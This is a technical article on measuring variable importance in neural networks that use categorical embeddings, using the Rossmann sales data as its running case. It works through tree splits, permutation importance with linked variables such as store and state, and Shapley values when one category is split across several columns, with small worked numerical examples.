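This freedom ends at the first ReLU. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) describes a test that transformed the inputs to a ReLU layer in an image classifier, froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers. The later layers can compensate if the units have only been reordered or rescaled, but they cannot undo a random rotation. The 1,000 units of the Rossmann network are therefore fixed except for their order and scale, unlike the store entries, but each unit mixes all seven variables.

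Guo and Berkhahn used Adam, an optimiser that sets a separate step size for each weight. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, studied models that, like an embedding followed by a dense layer, depend on two weight matrices only through their product. Under plain gradient descent, rotating the starting weights rotates the whole training run and leaves the product the same, but under Adam the product changes. Two transformers that started out computing the same function, with weights that differed only by such a rotation, diverged at the first step. By the end of training, the products of their attention weights were 56% apart.

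So the axes can affect which network Adam finds, but that doesn't give the individual entries a meaning. Reordering the entries or flipping their signs still makes no difference to Adam's training, so what ended up in the third store entry could as easily have ended up in the seventh with the opposite sign.

### Interactions are a separate problem

Dividing an effect that two variables produce together is difficult in any model, including trees, and a better choice of coordinates would not settle it. In the six-row sales example, promotion adds 6 to sales in Bavaria and 3 in the other two states. The tree split on promotion first, so promotion received a credit of 24 and state received 6. A tree that split Bavaria from the other states first, as one in a random forest must when promotion is missing from the random subset, would make the same predictions, but promotion would receive 27 and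 state 3.

ReLU units create the same ambiguity. If state and promotion each add 3 to a unit whose constant is −4, the unit outputs 2 when both are present and 0 when only one is. Nothing in the network determines how much of the 2 is due to state, so any split between state and promotion is a convention.

The influence of store and state is hard to separate because each store lies in one state. A store embedding with six more entries could hold a copy of its state's embedding, and the network could then ignore the state table without changing the forecast for any real row. The data therefore do not determine how much influence is stored in each table, and shuffling either column alone puts stores in the wrong states. Guo and Berkhahn found no strong correlation between the embeddings of different variables, which suggests that training did not simply store the same information twice.

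### What the embeddings did show

Guo and Berkhahn did find patterns in the whole vectors. They plotted the state embeddings in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points close together. The positions resembled the map of Germany, with Saxony, Thuringia and Saxony-Anhalt in one cluster and western states in another, although the network had no geographical data. They suggest this is probably because neighbouring states have similar economies and cultures, and so similar sales. The resemblance is a judgement by eye, based on 12 points.

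Guo and Berkhahn trained a version of the network with a 50-entry vector for each store on the first 90% of the days. They computed the principal components, the directions along which the 1,115 vectors spread out most. Sales followed a smooth curve along the first component but had no direct relation to the second or to two directions picked at random. Guo and Berkhahn suspect these other directions hold store properties that matter only in combination with other variables.

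This is informative, but it depends on how training scaled the vectors as well as on what the network computes. Rotating the embedding leaves the stores' principal components intact, but rescaling some of its dimensions can put a different direction first without changing any forecast. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, raise the same objection to the tests used to compare word embeddings. Some transformations change an embedding's test scores but not the training objective, so one embedding can beat another through arbitrary differences. An importance ranking also needs a comparison with promotion or weekday, which the first component doesn't provide.

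Guo and Berkhahn define a distance between two stores that does not depend on the coordinates of their vectors. It is the average change in the forecast when one store replaces the other and everything else stays the same. For 10,000 random pairs of stores, this distance rose with the distance between the store vectors roughly in a straight line, within clear upper and lower bounds. Stores with similar vectors therefore get similar forecasts, although the vectors reproduce the forecast distances only approximately. The replacement often pairs a store with a state it isn't in, which weakens the measure.

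### Feeding the embeddings to trees

Guo and Berkhahn also gave the learned embeddings to other methods as inputs. The table shows the mean absolute percentage error on test data after training on 200,000 sampled rows. In its "original" columns, the trees received each category as an integer, while the neural network and the nearest-neighbour method, which averages the most similar past rows, received one-hot encodings.

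| Method | Random test rows, original | Random test rows, embeddings | Latest 10% of days, original | Latest 10% of days, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 31.5% | 9.9% | 29.0% | 11.6% |
| Random forest | 16.7% | 8.9% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 12.2% | 7.1% | 15.2% | 11.5% |
| Neural network | 7.0% | 7.0% | 10.1% | 9.3% |

Embeddings cut the boosted trees' error by more than 40% on random test rows, to the network's level. The gain was smaller when forecasting the latest days, and the trees still did worse than the network. Part of the improvement probably comes from the order of the values, since splitting along a direction that follows sales separates strong stores from weak ones, unlike splitting at an arbitrary store number.

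The embeddings also contain information about the outcome, because the network learned them by predicting sales. According to its manual, MLJFlux, a current software package that turns embeddings into inputs for other models, likewise needs the target variable for this step. Guo and Berkhahn did not test trees given each store's average past sales instead of embeddings, so their table can't show how much of the gain needed a neural network.

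These results date from 2016, and the main boosting libraries now have their own ways of handling categories. *Beyond IID* (2026), the broadest recent comparison of trees and networks by type of table, tests 11 models on 142 data sets. Some are foundation models, which are networks trained in advance on many tables that take a new table's training rows as input and need no further training. They matched or beat the rest on tables of up to 100,000 training rows. Tuned tree ensembles and conventional networks led on larger tables and on grouped data, where the test rows come from customers or hospitals that are absent from the training data. Several of the researchers work for a company that develops foundation models, which makes the finding that these models trailed there more credible. The full Rossmann table has about a million rows, which puts it in the size range where trees and conventional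 networks led. An embedding table alone would not help with grouped data, because a new store has no row in it.

Networks may still have an advantage on tables with many categorical columns. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared boosted trees, conventional networks and a foundation model, all without tuning, on 1,815 mostly small tables. Each family performed best on about a third of them. On average, 57% of the columns were categorical in the tables where networks did best, compared with 44% where boosted trees did best. The researchers attribute this difference to embeddings, but they did not test that explanation, and the tables where networks did best were also larger.

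### Adding up gain over embedding columns

Trees trained on the network's embeddings come with a feature ranking, so they seem to offer a way around the network's lack of one. In *XGBoost and embeddings*, a thread on the forum of the online course fast.ai, a practitioner working on the Rossmann data suggests training the XGBoost library on the embedding columns and adding up the F scores of all the columns that came from the store variable. A column's F score is the number of times the trees split on it.

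Adding the scores of a variable's embedding columns is sound if the score is total gain, XGBoost's version of impurity importance, because each column belongs to one variable. XGBoost can also report the average gain per split, which does not add up in this way. Split counts do add up, but they don't measure gain, since a split that separates four rows counts as much as one that separates a million. Google's course page *Variable importances* warns against comparing one variable's summed split scores with another's number of splits.

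Even a correct sum can mislead, because trees split on one embedding entry at a time and the choice of axes is arbitrary. For example, four stores might have embeddings (3, −2), (−1, 2), (2, −3) and (−2, 1). The first two sell 10 and the others sell 6, so the squared differences from the average add up to 16. The best single cut on either entry isolates one store and reduces this total by 5.3, and a second cut removes the other 10.7. The same mixing matrix as before replaces the first entry with the sum of the two, so the first entries become 1, 1, −1 and −1, and one cut removes all 16.

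The network's forecasts are identical in the two versions, but the tree splits on store twice in the original version and once in the mixed one. The total gain is 16 in both only because the tree has nothing else to split on. If a split on promotion had a gain of 10 at the top, the tree would split on promotion first in the original version and on store first in the mixed one. As the six-row example showed, the order of the splits changes how much credit each variable gets.

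The number of columns matters too. A tree can split store at 1,114 points when it is coded as an integer, and at up to 11,140 when it is coded as ten embedding columns, while promotion still has only one split point. Guo and Berkhahn also let each boosted tree use a random 70% of the columns. With seven columns, many trees are built without store, but with 41, practically every tree gets several of the ten store columns. Longer embeddings seem to raise importance scores in networks as well. In *Feature importance in deep learning*, another thread on the fast.ai forum, a practitioner reports that shuffling made categorical variables look far more important than numerical ones, and that the gap shrank after capping embeddings at 10 numbers instead of up to 600.

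Li and colleagues' out-of-bag correction for impurity importance is calculated at each split, so it could also be summed over the ten store columns. But it relies on rows whose outcomes weren't used to build the tree's inputs, and the network has already used those outcomes to learn the embeddings. The leak is probably small in the Rossmann sample, which has about 180 training rows per store. The Amazon employee records have fewer than five rows per resource, so their embeddings should come from a network trained on separate rows.

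## Shuffling a column when variables are linked

Permutation importance is the rise in a trained model's error when one variable's values are shuffled across the rows. It is calculated the same way for a forest and a network, and it avoids the arbitrary axes of an embedding because it uses only the network's forecasts. The score is hard to interpret when the shuffled variable is linked to another, as a store is linked to its state.

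### Computing the score

Leo Breiman introduced the measure for random forests in 2001. For a table of N rows, the importance of variable j is

importance(j) = (1/N) × Σ [ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with j shuffled)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) ]

Here yᵢ is the outcome in row i, xᵢ holds the row's inputs, f is the trained model, which stays unchanged, and L is the loss, such as the squared error.

The tree grown on the six sales rows predicts 12 for Bavaria with a promotion, 9 for the other states with a promotion, and 6 without a promotion. These predictions match every row, so the error before shuffling is zero. The table shows one possible shuffle of the promotion column.

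| State | Promotion | Shuffled promotion | Sales | Forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bavaria | yes | no | 12 | 6 | 36 |
| Bavaria | no | yes | 6 | 12 | 36 |
| Berlin | yes | yes | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Berlin | no | no | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Hesse | yes | no | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Hesse | no | yes | 6 | 9 | 9 |

The errors average 15, but a different shuffle would give a different number. Over all possible orders, the average is 9 for promotion and 2 for state. In practice, analysts shuffle several times and average the results.

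The importance score also depends on which rows the analyst uses. Suppose a model learns one average per store from m training rows each, and the outcome contains noise with variance σ². Each learned average then has a random error with variance σ²/m. On new rows, this error affects the shuffled and unshuffled forecasts equally and cancels out. On the training rows, the unshuffled forecasts partly fit the noise, which adds about 2σ²/m to the score. This is about 1% of the noise variance with 180 rows per store, as in the Rossmann sample, but more than 40% with fewer than five rows per category, as in the Amazon employee records.

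### Shuffling the table or the embedding

Shuffling the store column of the original table might give a row from store 523 the store number 88. The first dense layer then receives the whole embedding of store 88, which it also received in training.

Shuffling the embedding entries separately creates vectors that belong to no store. With the two stores from the earlier example, (2, 1) and (−1, 2), swapping only the first entries produces (−1, 1) and (2, 2). The resulting score also depends on the axes used for the embedding. With weights of 3 and −1, the swap changes the first store's total from 5 to −4. In the mixed version, with stores (3, 1) and (1, 2) and weights of 3 and −4, the same swap changes it from 5 to −1. Swapping whole embeddings changes it from 5 to −5 in both versions.

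Shuffling a single embedding entry can be useful for choosing embedding lengths. *DimGrow* (2025), which proposes a way to do this, describes shuffling either a variable's whole embedding or one entry of it. The aim is to find which entries a particular network can do without, so it doesn't matter that the results are specific to that network's axes.

Preprocessing is another reason to shuffle a column in the original table. The fast.ai library adds a 0/1 column that marks missing values in a numerical variable. In *Feature importance in deep learning*, one practitioner shuffles the variable in the original table and then reruns the preprocessing, so the marker matches the shuffled values. Shuffling only the processed column would leave the marker in its original order, where it would no longer match.

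Shuffling is easy to implement incorrectly. Another participant in the thread ranked 37 Rossmann inputs and found store in 17th place and promotion in 27th, with every score within 0.009 of zero. For numerical outcomes, the posted code passed the original table to the network instead of the shuffled copy, so the scores did not measure the effect of shuffling. The first practitioner suggested checking that a column with the same value in every row scores zero, but this would not have exposed the error because every score was about zero. The practitioner's other suggestion, to remove four variables by hand, retrain each time and compare the order, probably would have exposed it.

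### Store and state in the Rossmann data

Guo and Berkhahn's data covers 1,115 stores in 12 states. That makes 13,380 store-state pairs, but only 1,115 can occur because each store is in one state. If every state had the same number of rows, shuffling only the state column would put 11 out of 12 rows into an impossible pair. The share is somewhat lower when states have different numbers of rows. Training never adjusted the network's forecasts for impossible pairs, so those forecasts can take almost any value.

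In an invented example, stores 1 and 2 are in Bavaria and sell 12 and 10, while stores 3 and 4 are in Berlin and sell 8 and 6. Three networks each forecast sales by adding a store amount to a state amount, and all three forecast the real rows perfectly. Each importance score is the average rise in squared error over all possible shuffles of a column.

| Network | Store amounts | State amounts (Bavaria, Berlin) | Store shuffled | State shuffled | Both shuffled together | Store shuffled within its state |
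|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 10, 8, 6 | 0, 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| B | 10, 8, 10, 8 | 2, −2 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| C | 2, 0, 18, 16 | 10, −10 | 130 | 200 | 10 | 2 |

When one column is shuffled at a time, store scores higher than state in network A but lower in networks B and C. Both scores are huge in network C because two large amounts that cancel on real rows no longer cancel after shuffling.

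Shuffling both columns together, so that each store keeps its state, gives a score of 10 for every network. This score measures how much the forecasts depend on the store, including its location. Shuffling stores only within each state gives 2, which reflects differences between stores in the same state. The other 8 comes from information that store and state share, and shuffling cannot show which column should get credit for it. Shuffling states within each store changes nothing because all of a store's rows have the same state, so state scores zero on this measure even in network C.

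The calendar variables are linked in the same way. Weekday, day, month and year allow 7 × 31 × 12 × 3 = 7,812 combinations, but the data cover fewer than a thousand dates. Shuffling month alone can create impossible dates such as 31 February. Shuffling the four columns together avoids this, but leaves only three scores for the whole network, one each for place, date and promotion. Promotions may also follow the calendar. An analyst who needs more detail can shuffle dates within the same month and year, which isolates the effect of weekday and day of the month.

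Shuffling state alone is still the right test if the concern is a faulty data feed that fills in wrong states, because the deployed network would then receive the same impossible rows.

Shuffling linked columns together can change a ranking considerably. *Football Transfer case as an example of Feature Importance and Partial Dependence*, a post on the fast.ai forum, describes a network trained to predict the fees for European football transfers from 2008 to 2018. When its creator shuffled one column at a time, the selling club's coach ranked first and the two clubs only fourth and fifth. The creator suspected that the network had spread each club's influence over the club's name, league and country. Shuffling each club's columns together put the buying club first by a large margin.

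The selling club's coach still ranked second. Coaches in this data often appear at only one club, and the coach was not grouped with the club, so the coach's score probably still reflects impossible pairs of coach and club. The creator preferred the grouped ranking because it matched their knowledge of football, which is weak evidence that the ranking is correct.

### Ten predictors with known coefficients

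Store and state are linked by a strict rule. Ordinary correlation makes some combinations rare instead of impossible, and Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, tested what that does to the score. They generated outcomes from a formula with ten predictors:

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0·x₆ + 0.5·x₇ + 0.8·x₈ + 1.2·x₉ + 1.5·x₁₀ + noise

Every predictor was spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. The predictors were independent, except that in one version x₁ and x₂ had a correlation parameter of 0.9. Hooker and Mentch fitted a linear model, a random forest and a neural network with one layer of 20 units to 2,000 rows, and repeated this 50 times.

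For a linear model fitted by least squares, they prove that the expected score is twice the squared coefficient times the variable's variance, regardless of the correlation between variables. The variance here is 1/12, so x₁ to x₅ should each score 0.167, x₉ should score 0.240 and x₁₀ should score 0.375.

All three models ranked the predictors correctly when they were independent. When x₁ and x₂ were correlated, the linear model still did, but the forest and the network ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, and often above x₉. To rank above x₉, x₁ or x₂ needs a score about 44% too high, so the errors went beyond the order of tied variables.

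More data helped only partly. In a second test, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ to 0.8, which should place the pair below x₃ to x₅, and varied the number of rows from 100 to 5,000. On their scale, 10 is the most important rank, and the pair's correct average rank would have been 4. When the correlation was weak, the error disappeared as the number of rows increased. When it was strong, the error shrank, but the pair's average rank never fell below 5.

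They trace the error to extrapolation, which is predicting for inputs far from the training data. To show this, they set the outcome equal to x₁ plus a little noise, so that x₂ had no effect. They again gave x₁ and x₂ a correlation of 0.9. The 200 training rows lay close to the diagonal of a square, and shuffling x₂ scattered them over the whole square, including corners that held no training data.

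In a corner with no training data, a tree predicts using a leaf that extends there from one of the two ends of the diagonal, where there is data. Suppose a row has x₁ = x₂ = 0.1, and shuffling changes its x₂ to 0.9. Trees that split on x₁ still predict about 0.1, while trees that split on x₂ predict about 0.9. If a quarter of the trees split on x₂, the forest's prediction rises to about 0.3, and the importance score for x₂ reflects an effect it does not have.

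Networks make less predictable errors. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on such data and found that their predictions differed more from one another farther from the diagonal. They suspect that the networks swing widely outside their training data, much as a high-degree polynomial does. Because the score squares the errors, swings in either direction raise it.

A revised version of *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) separates extrapolation error from a more basic feature of shuffling. Even when the formula is known exactly, shuffling treats linked variables as if one could change while the other stayed fixed, and whether that is sensible depends on the application. Extrapolation adds a further error when a flexible model has to estimate the formula. Because of this error, an analyst who repeatedly deletes the lowest-scoring variable may keep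 both variables in a correlated pair and discard a stronger predictor.

*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with the same formula, correlation and number of rows. The forest's scores for x₁ and x₂ were again too high, but this time the network's stayed close to the values for independent predictors. The network's mean squared error on new rows was about 0.01, the variance of the noise, so it had learned the formula almost exactly and apparently extrapolated it into the empty corners. The forest's error was 0.12. The two teams used different software, and how badly a network extrapolates probably depends on how it is trained. Shuffling linked variables can therefore make a network's scores too high, as Hooker and Mentch found, but it does not always do so.

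### Conditional shuffling and retraining

Conditional shuffling replaces a value with one plausible given the rest of the row. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues did this for forests in 2008 by shuffling a variable only among rows that a tree's splits on the other variables group together. Shuffling stores within their state applies the same idea.

The conditional score measures what a variable adds beyond the others, so it may not follow the size of the coefficients. Borgonovo and colleagues calculate that when x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9, the correct conditional score for x₁ drops from 0.167 to 0.033. That is below the score of x₇, whose coefficient is half as large, because x₂ already supplies most of what x₁ could add. Hooker and Mentch recommend also removing or shuffling the pair together and retraining, since the pair's joint importance cannot be worked out from the separate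 scores.

The main drawback is the need for a model of each variable given all the others. In a simulation this model is known, but in practice someone has to estimate it. For the store column, that means predicting which of 1,115 stores a row came from, based on its other columns.

Dropping a column and retraining avoids inputs that don't occur in the data. For a linear model with independent variables, the score is half the shuffling score, so scores from the two methods are not directly comparable. In the four-store example, a model retrained without the store column would predict the state averages, 11 and 7, and have an error of 1, half the within-state shuffling score. Retraining without the state column would not increase the error.

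Retraining neural networks takes a lot of computation and gives noisy results. Guo and Berkhahn averaged five networks for their forecasts, and doing the same for each importance score would require training 35 new networks to score the seven Rossmann variables. The creator of the football network found that retraining gave unstable results even after many cycles for a single variable, and went back to shuffling.

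Another version shuffles the column first and then trains a new model on the shuffled table, which keeps the number of inputs the same. Hooker and Mentch compared this with ordinary shuffling for a forest that predicted hourly bike rentals from 14 variables. Temperature looked important under ordinary shuffling but quite unimportant after retraining, probably because the data also include a "feels-like" temperature. An analyst who selected variables by ordinary shuffling might have kept temperature and discarded the year.

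Retraining can mislead too. Hooker and colleagues cite work by Mentch and Zhou showing that a column of noise can improve predictions when the data contain little signal. They consider it best to combine the two ideas by replacing the values conditionally and then training a new model. All of these methods require at least one more model, which is why the paper's subtitle includes the phrase "There Is No Free Variable Importance".

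### Restricted permutations

Borgonovo and colleagues offer a conditional shuffle that needs no retraining of the original model. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Convert each variable to a bell-curve scale according to the rank of its values.
2. Predict the variable of interest from the others on that scale.
3. Shuffle only the prediction errors and add them back.
4. Convert the results to the original scale.

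New values therefore always stay within the range of the observed ones. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new rows follow the same distribution as the real ones if a Gaussian copula describes the links between variables, meaning that the variables are jointly normal once each is converted to a bell-curve scale. In the ten-predictor test, this method brought the scores of the network and the linear model close to the correct values, while the forest's scores varied more.

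The assumption suits smooth correlations between numerical variables. Store and state have no natural order, so ranking them would mean ranking arbitrary codes, and a bell curve can't represent the rule that each store is in one state. Shuffling within groups is simpler for such variables and preserves the rule exactly.

Their second test used the Boston Housing data, which have 506 rows, 13 variables and house values as the outcome. Of the three models they analysed, a linear regression with interaction terms predicted best, with a test R² of 0.92, but was the most affected by extrapolation. Ordinary shuffling of the share of land zoned for large plots raised its squared error by about 220, more than twice the variance of the house values (84). The restricted shuffle raised it by only 0.72. Hooker and Mentch's reassuring result for linear models therefore does not extend to models that multiply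 variables together.

Borgonovo and colleagues conclude that extrapolation had little effect on the network and the forest overall. The forest's scores barely changed. The network's ranking was stable, with access to highways and the property tax rate at the top under every method, but the ordinary score for highway access was about four times the restricted one. Anyone who interprets the sizes of the scores as well as their order would therefore still be misled.

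They also tried knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the variables that preserve the links between them. The zoning variable in the regression scored 54 with knockoffs and 0.72 with the restricted shuffle, a 75-fold difference, although both methods are meant to avoid implausible rows. At least one of them must have failed to do so there, and a single dataset of 506 rows is weak evidence that the effect on networks is low.

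### Whether longer embeddings raise the score

A practitioner in *Feature importance in deep learning* narrowed the importance gap between categorical and numerical variables by capping embeddings at 10 entries instead of 600. The practitioner explained the gap by noting that shuffling a category replaces dozens of numbers, while shuffling a continuous variable replaces one.

An embedding's length alone cannot change the importance score. For example, a store with embedding (2, 1) and weights 3 and −1 has a weighted total of 5. If every entry is written twice with half the weight, the embedding becomes (2, 2, 1, 1), the weights become 1.5, 1.5, −0.5 and −0.5, and the total is still 5. The same holds for every other store, so the short and long embeddings give the same forecasts as each other, both before and after shuffling, and therefore the same importance.

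Embedding length can affect the score through training, because a longer embedding lets the network fit each category more closely. If the network fits noise, the score rises on the training rows but, by the earlier calculation, should not rise on new ones. The practitioner recalls comparing accuracy on held-out rows, so overfitting is a less likely explanation.

The network may instead rely more on the variable. Many Rossmann columns outside Guo and Berkhahn's seven, such as the distance to the nearest competitor, describe a store and hardly change from day to day. A long store embedding can encode their effects, but a short one may force the network to use the columns themselves. Capping the embedding's length would then move importance from store to the numerical columns, much as importance moved between store and state in networks A and B.

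The practitioner's evidence is also weaker than it appears. The embedding length of 600 was only an upper limit. The library's rule set the length to 1.6 times the number of categories raised to the power 0.56, which gives 81 entries for 1,115 stores, and the cap of 10 shortened only variables with more than 28 categories. The gap between shuffling and retraining was less obvious on a census data set whose categorical variables had few categories, but because the rule ties length to cardinality, this comparison can't separate their effects. In *Feature importance in deep learning*, the same practitioner later rescaled the scores and found that shuffling and retraining gave comparable relative importances.

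No published experiment appears to vary the embedding length while holding everything else fixed. A useful test would be to train the Rossmann network with store embeddings of 10 and 81 entries, using several random starts for each, and measure importance on new rows by shuffling the store column both alone and together with every column it determines. If only the score from shuffling store alone rose with length, the network would just be getting information from the longer embedding that it had previously taken from the other columns. If both scores rose, the network would depend more on the store's identity.

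## Shapley values when one category becomes several columns

The credit each variable gets depends on the order of the tree's splits, as the two versions of the six-row sales tree showed. The Shapley value removes this dependence by averaging each variable's contribution over every possible order.

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide the gains of a cooperative game among its players. In machine learning, the players are the model's inputs, and the gain is the difference between one prediction and the average prediction. Lundberg and Lee popularised this use in 2017 under the name SHAP.

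### Averaging over orders

For n players, the Shapley value of player i is

φ(i) = Σ [ s! × (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the model's average forecast when only the variables in the set S are known. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and s is the number of variables in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the variables in S come before i. Two players have only two orders, so the formula becomes

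φ(1) = ½ × [ v(1) − v(nothing) ] + ½ × [ v(1 and 2) − v(2) ]

The six-row sales tree forecasts 12 for Bavaria with a promotion. With nothing known, the forecast is the average, 8. If only the promotion is known, it is 10, the average of 12, 9 and 9. If only the state is known, it is 9, the average of 12 and 6. Promotion adds 2 when it comes first and 3 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 2.5. State adds 1 when it comes first and 2 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1.5. The two values add up to 4, the difference between the forecast of 12 and the average of 8.

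Analysts usually average the absolute shares over all rows to get a global importance. In this example, that gives 2 for promotion and 0.67 for state, a ratio of three to one. The ratio was four to one for impurity importance and 4.5 to one for shuffling.

A share can also reflect parts of the model that a row never reaches. The tree forecasts 6 for Bavaria without a promotion, as it does for every state without one, but state still gets a share of 0.5 because in one of the two orders it comes first, while a promotion is still possible. In *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2022) prove that when a model switches between two linear formulas, variables that appear only in the unused formula can also get a share.

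### Two ways to fill in a missing variable

A trained model needs a value for every input, so a missing variable has to be filled in with other values. For marginal Shapley values, also called interventional, these come from the whole dataset. For conditional Shapley values, they come only from rows that match the known variables. The two methods give the same values in the six-row example, because every state has one day with a promotion and one without.

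They disagree for the four stores from the shuffling example, where networks A, B and C make the same forecasts from different store and state amounts. The table shows the shares for store 1 in Bavaria, whose forecast of 12 is 3 above the average.

| Network | Store, marginal | State, marginal | Store, conditional | State, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
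| C | −7 | 10 | 2 | 1 |

The marginal shares differ between networks because the calculation puts store 1 in Berlin, and the networks' forecasts for that combination differ. The conditional shares use only real combinations, so they are the same for all three networks. Knowing the store gives a forecast of 12, and knowing only the state gives 11, the average for Bavaria. Store therefore adds 3 if it is added first and 1 if it is added second, while state adds 2 or 0.

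Both marginal and conditional values have defenders, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* compares their positions. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend marginal values for almost all uses because using conditional values confuses association with causation. For example, Network A ignores state, yet state gets a conditional share of 1. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) proves that a variable the model never uses always has a marginal share of zero, but that its conditional share is guaranteed to be zero only if the variable is independent of the others.

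Aas, Jullum and Løland take the opposite view for risk management. Marginal values evaluate the model at points that never occur in the data, which can produce implausibly large shares for correlated variables, such as −7 and 10 in network C. Chen and colleagues' advice to choose by purpose also applies here. An auditor who wants to know whether network A uses state should use marginal values.

Like conditional shuffling, conditional Shapley values require estimating the missing variables from the known ones, but for every possible set of known variables. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) finds the training rows closest to the explained row on the known variables and copies the missing values from them. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that two packages for conditional importances, shapr and xplainfi, provide no confidence intervals with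 established coverage guarantees.

Some software goes further than marginal sampling by drawing each missing variable separately, which also breaks the links among the missing variables and creates even more off-data inputs. Analysts in a study described in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) nevertheless rated this version the clearest. Because all these versions are called Shapley values, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends that every report state which one it uses.

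### Why the number of columns matters

When a category is encoded as several columns, the columns' Shapley values generally don't add up to the Shapley value of the category, though analysts often sum them.

Suppose a forecast rises by 12 once a numerical variable X and every column of a category Z are known, and doesn't change before then. In each order, the last player gets the whole 12. If Z is a single player, X and Z each come last in half the orders, so they get 6 each. If Z is two dummy columns, each of the three players comes last in a third of the orders and gets 4, so the two columns of Z get 8 together.

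| How Z enters the calculation | Players | Total for Z | Share of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| One player | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Two dummy columns | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Ten embedding entries | 11 | 10.9 | 1.1 |

When Z is represented by K columns, it gets K/(K + 1) of the gain. In a Rossmann model whose store embedding has ten entries and whose promotion embedding has one, store would get ten elevenths of such a joint effect and promotion would get one eleventh. The model and its forecasts are the same in every row of the table.

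Amoukou and colleagues state the general result for a model with one numerical variable X and one categorical variable Z. Let f be the model written in terms of Z, and let f̃ be the same model written in terms of Z's dummy columns. If the dummy columns form a single player, their Shapley value in f̃ equals that of Z in f, and the value of X is the same in both. If each column is a separate player, neither equality holds in general.

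The proof compares the average forecasts in the formula one by one. "State is Berlin" and "the dummy columns are 1 and 0" describe the same rows, so every average is the same whether the player is the state or the dummy columns together. Treating the columns as separate players adds averages that the original game doesn't have, such as the average forecast when the Berlin column is known but the Hesse column is not. It also changes the weights, which depend on the number of players.

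Shapley values always add up to the same total, so any error in the category's share causes an opposite error in the combined share of the other variables. This affects even analysts who are interested only in the numerical variables.

Extra columns don't always raise the category's share. The next table shows the same calculation for Bavaria with a promotion in the six-row tree, using conditional values.

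| Encoding of state | Total for state | Share of promotion |
|---|---|---|
| One player | 1.500 | 2.500 |
| Two dummy columns | 1.583 | 2.417 |
| Three one-hot columns | 1.375 | 2.625 |

A promotion adds more to sales in Bavaria than elsewhere, so its share is larger in orderings where the state is already known to be Bavaria when promotion is added. This happens often with one-hot coding, because the Bavaria column identifies the state by itself. It happens less often with dummy coding, which identifies Bavaria only once both columns are known to be zero. The direction of the error therefore depends on the encoding as well as the number of columns.

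### Additive models and embeddings

The gap disappears if the model adds an effect of X to an effect of Z. The marginal contribution of X is then its effect minus the average of that effect, whichever players came before it. X's share therefore doesn't depend on the number of columns, so the total for Z doesn't either. This also holds for conditional Shapley values if X and Z are independent.

A single network unit, before the ReLU, is additive in this sense. The two stores in the earlier embedding example had entries (2, 1) and (−1, 2), and the unit's weights were 3 and −1. The first store's total is 5, which is 5 above the average of the two stores. Its first entry accounts for 4.5 of this and its second for 0.5. After the mixing matrix changes the axes, the entries account for 3 and 2, which still sum to 5.

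This agreement no longer holds with a ReLU function. Suppose a promotion adds 5 to the same unit, and we compare the store (2, 1) with a promotion to a single reference row, the store (−1, 2) without one. The unit's output rises from 0 in the reference row to 10.

| Players | Total for store | Share of promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Store as one player | 7.50 | 2.50 |
| Two entries, original axes | 7.33 | 2.67 |
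| Two entries, mixed axes | 6.83 | 3.17 |

The totals for separate entries thus depend on the arbitrary choice of axes, but the score for the whole variable doesn't. Amoukou and colleagues prove that any smooth, reversible transformation of a vector-valued variable leaves its Shapley value unchanged. Multiplying every store's embedding by an invertible matrix is one such transformation.

### How large the error can be

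Amoukou and colleagues tested the practice of summing Shapley values over encoded columns on a model with three numerical variables and a category with the equally likely values a, b and c. The model used a different linear formula for each category, with coefficients 1, 3 and 5 for a; −5, −10 and −8 for b; and 6, 1 and 0 for c. Because the model was simple, they could compute the correct Shapley values and compare them with the sums.

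In the row they show, the sign of the category's share changed with the encoding, and the numerical variables' shares changed too. They also measured the relative error for 1,000 new rows, and it could be huge for almost all of them. Dummy coding did much worse than one-hot coding. This example is close to a worst case for summing, because the category has an effect only through the numerical variables and even reverses the direction of their effects.

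The error was smaller on real data. Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün (2021) used a random forest to predict income from four categorical variables in US census data (marital status, type of employer, race and education) in *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations*, an earlier version of the work. Summing the columns instead of grouping them changed the ranking of the variables for 10% of 5,000 people. For one married local government employee with a first-to-fourth-grade education, education looked important when the columns were summed but unimportant when they were grouped. The 10% is a rough figure because they computed both versions with a fast algorithm for trees that is inaccurate when variables are dependent.

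Analysts still add up the columns' Shapley values. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) do this in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* to estimate the total effect of race in boosted-tree models trained on US census data. They also note that with one-hot columns, a non-smoker's low risk of lung cancer can be credited twice, once because "smoker = no" is 1 and once because "smoker = yes" is 0.

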